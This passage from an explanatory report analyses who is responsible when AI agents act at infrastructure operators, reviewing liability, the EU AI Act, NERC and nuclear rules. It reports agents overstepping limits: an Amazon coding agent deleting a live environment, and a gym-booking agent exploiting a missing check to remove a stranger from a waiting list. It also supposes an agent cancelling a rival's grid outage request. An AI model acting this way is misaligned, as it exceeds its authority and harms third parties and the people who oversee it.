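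A contract can also shift only as much of a loss as the supplier has agreed to cover and can afford to pay. Suppose the blackout costs the grid company $5 million and the contract limits the integrator's liability to the $400,000 it received in fees. Even if the integrator is entirely at fault, the grid company bears $4.6 million. A higher limit would give the integrator a stronger reason to test the ratings, but it would probably also raise the price. Even then, a large claim might bankrupt a small integrator, so the grid company should not count on recovering the money.

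### The US roles framework of 2024

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. DHS addressed five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, owners and operators of infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector. It considered each group's part in five areas:

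- securing environments
- responsible design of models and systems
- data governance
- safe and secure deployment
- monitoring performance and impact

Among other measures, DHS recommended that AI developers test their models for failure modes and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It recommended that cloud providers check the hardware and software in their supply chains, and that infrastructure operators maintain strong cybersecurity controls on their AI systems and give the public meaningful information about how they use AI.

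These recommendations help separate what a model developer should do from what a grid company should do. But the five groups do not list the agent supplier or the integrator separately, and they cover only organisations, which leaves out the duty operator. The wrong rating in the storm example arose at the connection between supplier and user, where the framework helps least. The framework is also voluntary, and it describes good practice without determining who pays.

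The framework's present status is uncertain. DHS wrote it in consultation with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. All 23 board members supported the practices, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, expected the members to adopt the guidelines and persuade others to do so, and said the framework "will endure". DHS also intended to keep it up to date, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), a notice from the water industry's security information centre.

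The change of president removed most of that support. President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI under which DHS had developed the framework. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* reports that DHS dismissed everyone on its advisory committees on 20 January 2025. In March, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board.

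No announcement appears to have withdrawn the framework, so companies can still use it, but the AI board that was to promote it no longer exists. In July 2026, CISA set up new advisory councils called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that ANCHOR-CI builds on lessons from the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, another body that DHS abolished in March 2025. ANCHOR-CI is meant for sharing information and advice on infrastructure security in general, and does not directly replace the AI board.

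### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how a company and its critics can blame different things for the same event. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account that four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

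Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

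Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved, and the newspaper's sources also describe excessive permissions. The two accounts differ on which of these facts explains the outage.

If Kiro had held narrower permissions, the system would have rejected the deletion, which supports Amazon's explanation. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same broad permissions could also have deleted the environment without an agent. However, the engineer might well have tried a smaller repair first, so the error may have been more likely with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI, but the reported statements give no figures.

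The permissions and the agent's choice were probably both necessary for this outage, so fixing the permissions alone is still useful.

The phrase "user error" also raises Elish's concern. It directs attention to one engineer, but according to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which changes of this kind would normally require. Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which shows that it had the power to change these arrangements but does not prove that they were negligent. Because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, nearly every explanation except "user error" would place responsibility on Amazon.

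Outsiders cannot settle the question. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in the tool's reputation, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon employees wrote an internal review, but the public has only the company's summary. The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

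Amazon's retail business later described AI as a factor in some of its own outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a series of incidents. A contributing factor, according to the note, was new uses of generative AI for which best practices and safeguards were not yet fully established. The note concerned a different part of the company, so it does not show what went wrong with Kiro.

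### The gym booking behind Australia's notice

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an agent that had made unapproved changes in a booking system at a gym. The notice also addresses large organisations and infrastructure.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, an Australian man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, asked an agent to book him into fitness classes. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and was running on Anthropic's model Claude. It first reserved places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list.

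Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's message that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked the agent to restore the other person, but it could not. He then had it write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw.

Here too, who is responsible depends on which of the four meanings of responsibility is used. The agent's action and the missing check in the booking software together caused the harm. Andrew is answerable to the person who lost the place because he gave the agent the job. The software supplier is answerable to the gym.

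Andrew's share of the blame depends on what he knew. Before the first booking, he had little reason to expect the agent to bypass the gym's rules. By the second request, he could have seen that it had done so once, and a careful user would have told it to report back before changing anything. His failure to do so is a small fault compared with deliberately removing a stranger from a waiting list.

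Legal liability is less clear. According to IBTimes UK, three offences in Australia's Criminal Code cover conduct of this kind, but each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew asked only for a place in a class. No one has reported any charges. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but IBTimes UK notes that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack. The case comes close to Matthias's gap because nobody may have had the knowledge the offences require, but some people can still answer for what happened. If an agent is open source, there may also be no supplier that has made promises to the injured party or anyone else.

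The Australian Signals Directorate treats the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal by using a loophole in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. It also advises organisations that run online services to authenticate users properly and to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

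A grid company could face a similar problem. PJM gives priority to the earlier of two conflicting outage requests, so an agent could move its company's request up by cancelling a competitor's earlier one. A planner who asks an agent to "see whether we can get April" would not intend for it to do this. PJM's system has to verify that each cancellation comes from the company that filed the request, because PJM cannot control the instructions companies give their agents.

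### No documented case at a utility

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which an AI agent caused a power cut, an injury or unsafe water at a utility. The closest example is the hypothetical scenario by Thapa and colleagues.

This is weak evidence that agents are safe in such work. In the published projects, agents mostly advise people or run simulations, so they have had few opportunities to do physical harm. Companies may also record an incident under another name. If a planner approves a bad outage date on an agent's recommendation, the company may log only that the planner chose the wrong week. The Kiro outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the gym case because the user told his story.

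### The records an investigation needs

Investigators need records of people's decisions as well as of the agent's actions. For the storm example, they would want:

- everything the agent received, including its instructions, retrieved documents and data from tools
- the exact versions and settings of the model and the surrounding software
- the agent's permissions at the time, who granted them and when they last changed
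- every command, with measurements from the equipment that show what happened next
- what the duty operator's screen displayed, for how long, and which other alarms were active
- test results, earlier warnings from staff, and the decision to set the limit at 30 seconds

The supplier may hold the first two items, so the contract should give the infrastructure operator a right to them and state how long the supplier must keep them. The last two help establish whether it would be fair to blame the duty operator. A log that contains only "approved, 14:03:27" records that the duty operator approved the action and when, but not the circumstances.

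ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it takes effect. Tools can still leave gaps in the record because they may act outside what the company monitors. For example, the log might show that the agent called a switching tool, but not what the tool did.

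#### Why a complete log may not explain the action

Even a complete log shows mainly what happened and in what order. Any reasons the agent recorded for its choice are also model output and may not describe what actually produced the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest flagging discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviour. This can reveal that an explanation is wrong, but it cannot provide the right one.

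Investigators can also try to repeat the event. The result may differ because of the model's randomness, and the agencies also point to variations in the text it is processing and changes in its surroundings. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake in 2% of runs under the same conditions. If investigators repeat the situation 50 times, they have a 36% chance of never seeing the mistake (0.98⁵⁰). They would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Investigators cannot repeat the event if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model.

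Repeated runs are more useful for comparing causes. Investigators might run the storm 200 times with the winter rating and 200 times with the summer rating. If the agent proposes opening the breaker in 180 of the winter-rating runs and 4 of the summer-rating runs, the wrong rating largely explains the proposal, even though nobody can say what happened inside the model. Investigators may need even less to assign blame, because ordinary company records show who entered the rating, who skipped the test and who set the time limit.

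For incidents that involve many components, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investigators first identify who or what was supposed to control each hazard. They then ask why each control was inadequate and why people's decisions seemed reasonable to them at the time. In the storm example, these questions would lead investigators from the duty operator's approval to the missing rating on the screen, the time limit and the integrator's tests. If they looked only for the last person to make a mistake, they could stop at the approval.

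People are more likely to tell investigators the truth if their answers cannot expose them to civil or criminal liability. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and suggest ways to prevent them. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. The board would open an investigation only after a majority vote. Because it would focus on cyber incidents, it might not investigate a blackout that involved no attack, where an agent used its own permissions and the only fault was a wrong number.

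## Legal duties of infrastructure operators

As of late 2026, the binding duties that cover the use of an AI agent at a grid company or water utility come mostly from older law on reliability, safety and cybersecurity. The ROOT CAUSE Act is only a bill, and several other rules on AI in infrastructure are unfinished or not yet in effect.

| Instrument | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but they apply only from 2 December 2027 |
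| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Binding through national law |
| NERC reliability standards (US grid) | Binding |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules (US reactors) | Binding |
| New York's order on utilities' use of AI | Binding, but only requires reports |
| Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure | Binding, but only requires a risk policy |
| US law on reporting cyber incidents (CIRCIA) | Passed in 2022; the detailed rule is unfinished |
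| The two joint government guides | Advice |
| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | A concept note; voluntary even when complete |
| AI specifications for European aviation | Proposed |

### When an agent is a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Aircraft, trains and medical devices come under separate product laws.

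Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers health, safety or property. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

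An AI agent that drafts outage reports for a European grid company is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it has no safety function and a mistake in a report endangers nobody directly. The Act also exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk of harm, provided that the supplier documents why the exemption applies. The agent's classification could change if crews began to rely on its reports to decide whether a line was safe to touch.

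The risk from the second agent, which recommends switching, depends on its purpose. Bad advice mostly costs money if the agent only looks for ways to reduce energy losses, but can damage equipment if it proposes how to relieve overloads. The definition contains no exception for advice that a person approves, and people miss many errors. This weakens the argument that the agent is not high-risk because the duty operator makes the decision and relays protect the line. The exemption for preparatory tasks probably does not apply, because it requires that the system not materially influence the decision, and recommendations are meant to influence decisions. A company would be prudent to treat this agent as high-risk.

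The third agent executes switching, and the recital and the article give opposite answers on whether it is high-risk. The recital excludes components that the infrastructure needs in order to function, which would include an agent the company relies on for everyday switching. On that reading, a pressure monitor would be high-risk and an agent that runs the pumps would not. Under the second test in the article, the switching agent would be high-risk because a wrong command can injure a worker. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as covering components whose failure may endanger people or property. Their reading is stronger, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

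### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 binds the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
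- stop it in a way that leaves the process in a safe state

How the last requirement can be met depends on the process being controlled. A stop button that just ended chlorine dosing would not meet it. The provider may build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to put in place. Article 14 does not require human approval before the system acts. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act allows fully automated operation, and suitable oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

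Article 26 binds the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. A grid company would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk
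- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

In the earlier storm example, a regulator could ask under Article 26 whether a duty operator with 30 seconds to decide had the necessary support, and whether the company had control over the incorrect line rating. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

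A grid company can also become a provider without selling anything. If it gives a general-purpose assistant the task of relieving overloads and the tools to do it, it changes the assistant's intended purpose, which can make the system high-risk. The company then has the provider's duties, including those under Article 14. This matters because a company may find it easier to build an agent from a commercial language model than to buy a finished product.

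### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. The EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

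The Act also largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company might therefore hurry to install an agent before then, but it could lose the exemption if the supplier replaces the language model and the replacement counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Other EU law applies in the meantime. A 2017 regulation on system operation requires transmission companies to train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time. NIS2 requires companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers.

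### Certified staff on the US grid

NERC's standards affect AI agents by regulating the work they do. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. NERC defines a "System Operator" as an individual who operates the grid, or directs its operation, from a control centre. An agent cannot hold the certificate, so it cannot fill one of these positions.

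It is less clear whether the certified person may let an agent do the switching. The staffing rule does not forbid automation, since grid companies already use software that adjusts power stations every few seconds without human approval. The rule also does not set a minimum level of attention. If an agent made 150 switching moves in a shift while one certified person watched, the company would have met the staffing rule, but a regulator could reasonably question whether that person was operating the grid.

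An agent has less discretion when an order comes from another company. A company that receives an Operating Instruction from its grid operator must carry it out unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. An agent's calculation that using a different breaker would be better does not exempt the company from this duty.

NERC's cybersecurity standards (CIP) cover programmable devices whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An agent that executes switching would probably meet that test, and one that recommends a remedy for an overload might. An agent that drafts outage reports would not, although the company may still have to protect the information the agent handles. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that CIP's requirements on access, change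 management and vulnerability assessment may be hard to meet if a model changes often or runs with little human oversight.

A vendor can also change a hosted model without triggering the rules. CIP-010 requires companies to record a baseline for each protected system, such as its software versions and open network ports, and to authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) argues that a vendor's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing that baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect it. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells advice on this subject, but the gap is plausible because updating a model on the vendor's servers doesn't have to change anything on the utility's own equipment.

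If an agent's decision breaks a reliability standard, the company faces the penalty. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether regulators would treat the decision exactly like a human one, but the penalties cover unintentional violations too. NERC also considers whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with investigators. FERC's market rules may also apply. If power stations use similar AI models to set their bids and the bids move together, FERC could suspect manipulation even though nobody intended it.

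FERC ordered new standards connected with AI in July 2026, but they concern data centres as consumers of electricity, not AI that helps to run the grid. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational* (2026) reports that NERC must file the first of these standards by 31 December 2026.

### Licensed operators at nuclear controls

Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate a reactor's controls, the devices that directly affect its reactivity or power level. A licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Other equipment that could affect the power level may be operated only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

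Reactors also have automatic systems that act without a person, such as those that shut the reactor down, so the licensing rule does not ban automation. But the plant's safety case has to cover any such system. An owner may change the plant without the NRC's prior approval only if the change passes a series of tests, including that it does not more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment. An owner would struggle to show this for a language model that moved control rods, while an agent that arranges maintenance paperwork raises far fewer questions.

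The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published papers on AI but no rule specific to AI agents. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that assists a person's decision to AI that decides without human intervention, with closer regulatory scrutiny expected as autonomy grows. In 2024 the NRC and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a joint paper with principles for developers. The licensing rules may change, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations by November 2026.

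### New York's inquiry and other state action

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The first inventories are due by 16 November. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

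The order only opens an inquiry, although Utility Dive's headline called it an audit. The commission has made no findings about any utility's agents. Its reasons for the inquiry include invented answers, configuration errors, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness", which it warned could affect the safety and reliability of infrastructure. It will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

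The utilities' replies so far are general. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, mapping and inspections, and to find equipment problems early. Neither statement addresses how much authority any AI system has.

New York's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An inventory could therefore list both a demand-forecasting tool and an agent that files outage requests. To decide which systems deserve attention, the commission would need to know what each one is allowed to do and who can stop it.

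Other states are at an earlier stage. Mondaq reports that Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and planned a workshop for October 2026. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for a review that would cover how much human oversight each system has. The petition creates no duty for the utilities unless the state's regulator acts on it.

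Montana has gone slightly further with legislation. Its Right to Compute Act (2025) mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The organisation using the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy, which it can do after the system is already running. It must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, but otherwise has wide freedom over what the policy contains.

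### The NIST profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and the institute plans a profile of it for critical infrastructure. NIST's *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) introduced the project on 7 April 2026 and included both office IT and operational technology in its scope. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards, lists possible uses, including an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. NIST has invited companies and standards bodies to join a group that will contribute to drafts, but it appears not to have published a draft of the profile yet.

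A voluntary profile can still have legal consequences. A company in Montana has to consider NIST's framework or a comparable one when it writes its policy. Elsewhere, a customer who sues after a blackout could cite the finished profile as evidence of what a careful utility would have done. Mondaq expects the legal theories in such cases to include negligence and, for the vendor, product liability. It also warns that ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

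### Shared authority in aviation

Aviation has a more precise way to describe how much authority an AI system has. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out these levels in a 2024 concept paper:

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that a person directs | Full |
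| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and works with the person towards a shared goal | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

On this scale, the grid agent that drafts reports would be at level 1A and the agent that recommends switching at level 1B. The agent that executes switching could be at level 2A if a duty operator directs each move, 2B if the operator supervises it, or 3A if the operator waits for an alert. The AI Act might treat these three versions alike. EASA's concept paper gives guidance only for machine learning at levels 1 and 2, so it offers no accepted way to show that a level 3 system is safe.

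EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The specifications draw on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and their equipment, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when making aviation rules. Pilots and air traffic controllers will still need their own licences after EASA finishes the specifications.

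### Reporting an incident

Infrastructure operators already have to report many kinds of failure, usually because of what happened and not because AI was involved.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-008 | A cyber attack that compromises or disrupts protected grid systems | 1 hour |
| NERC EOP-004 | A major grid event, such as the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes (200 for smaller companies) | Normally 24 hours |
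| NRC | A declared emergency or another listed event at a reactor | 1, 4 or 8 hours |
| NIS2 (EU) | An incident that severely disrupts a service or causes considerable damage | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report |
| CIRCIA (US, rule unfinished) | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |
| AI Act (in practice from December 2027) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days |

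In the storm example, 8,000 homes and a warehouse lost power for four hours. At 2 kilowatts each, the homes account for 16 megawatts, far below NERC's reporting threshold. The US Department of Energy also requires a report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. An agent could therefore cause a series of similar outages without triggering either report, though a state might require one.

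Mondaq expects the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to cover AI-related breaches, but the law may not cover damage that an agent does with permissions its company gave it. It defines a cyber incident as one that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority".

Under the AI Act, the deployer must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and the provider normally reports it to the authorities. The provider has two days to report a serious and *irreversible* disruption of critical infrastructure, which a four-hour power cut probably is not. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. If the power cut ruined food in a warehouse, the provider might have to report the loss within 15 days as serious harm to property. The Act narrows the provider's reporting duty where other EU law already requires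 equivalent reports.

### Rules on the system, the person and the outcome

The AI Act mainly regulates systems before anyone uses them. It places duties on the supplier, who can correct a fault for every customer, but those duties apply only after someone has decided that the system is high-risk. As the three grid agents show, that decision can depend on one definition.

Certificates and licences regulate the person, make clear who has authority, and can stop a company from leaving a control room to software. They do not ensure that the work is manageable, because a certified duty operator satisfies the staffing rule even with only 30 seconds to approve a proposal.

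Other rules regulate the outcome. US drinking water rules, for example, do not allow the disinfectant level in treated surface water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours, whether a person, a conventional controller or an agent sets the dose. In the chlorine example, the hand samples of 0.4 and 0.45 were below the utility's own limit but above the federal one, so the utility could have been close to a dangerous failure without breaking this rule.

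Most sectors combine these approaches. A US nuclear plant must use approved equipment, employ licensed staff and stay within radiation limits. A small water utility usually must employ certified staff and meet water quality limits, but it has to provide much less evidence about its control software. An agent could therefore start dosing a town's water after a much shorter review than the years it would need at a reactor.

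### Whether AI needs its own rules

Existing law has a large advantage because a company cannot escape it by handing work to an agent. The grid must stay within its limits and the water must be safe, whatever software the company uses. Such rules also remain useful as agents change, whereas a rule written for one kind of agent could be obsolete before it takes effect. The AI Act's delay shows how long detailed standards can take.

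Supporters of this route want industry to supply the details. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, recommends using established frameworks instead of inventing new ones. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, is developing a common risk framework called SAFERai.power, with autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers for different uses. It has more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. They know the work well, but some also sell the products the framework will assess. Utilities are not required to use the framework.

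The argument for specific rules is that the existing ones leave gaps. Outcome rules give little warning of a rare disaster, because an agent can comply for years before it fails badly. Reliability standards bind grid companies and power stations but not the developer of the language model they use. Regulators also lack basic information. In August 2026, Mondaq found no state utility commission that had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and New York is only now asking its utilities where they use it.

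The gaps in US grid law look narrow enough to close by amending existing standards. NERC could require companies to treat a supplier's model update as a change that needs approval, and could state who is responsible for an order that an agent sends. Event report forms could include a question on whether an agent proposed or carried out the action. Water utilities are a harder case because they have no equivalent of NERC's standards to amend.
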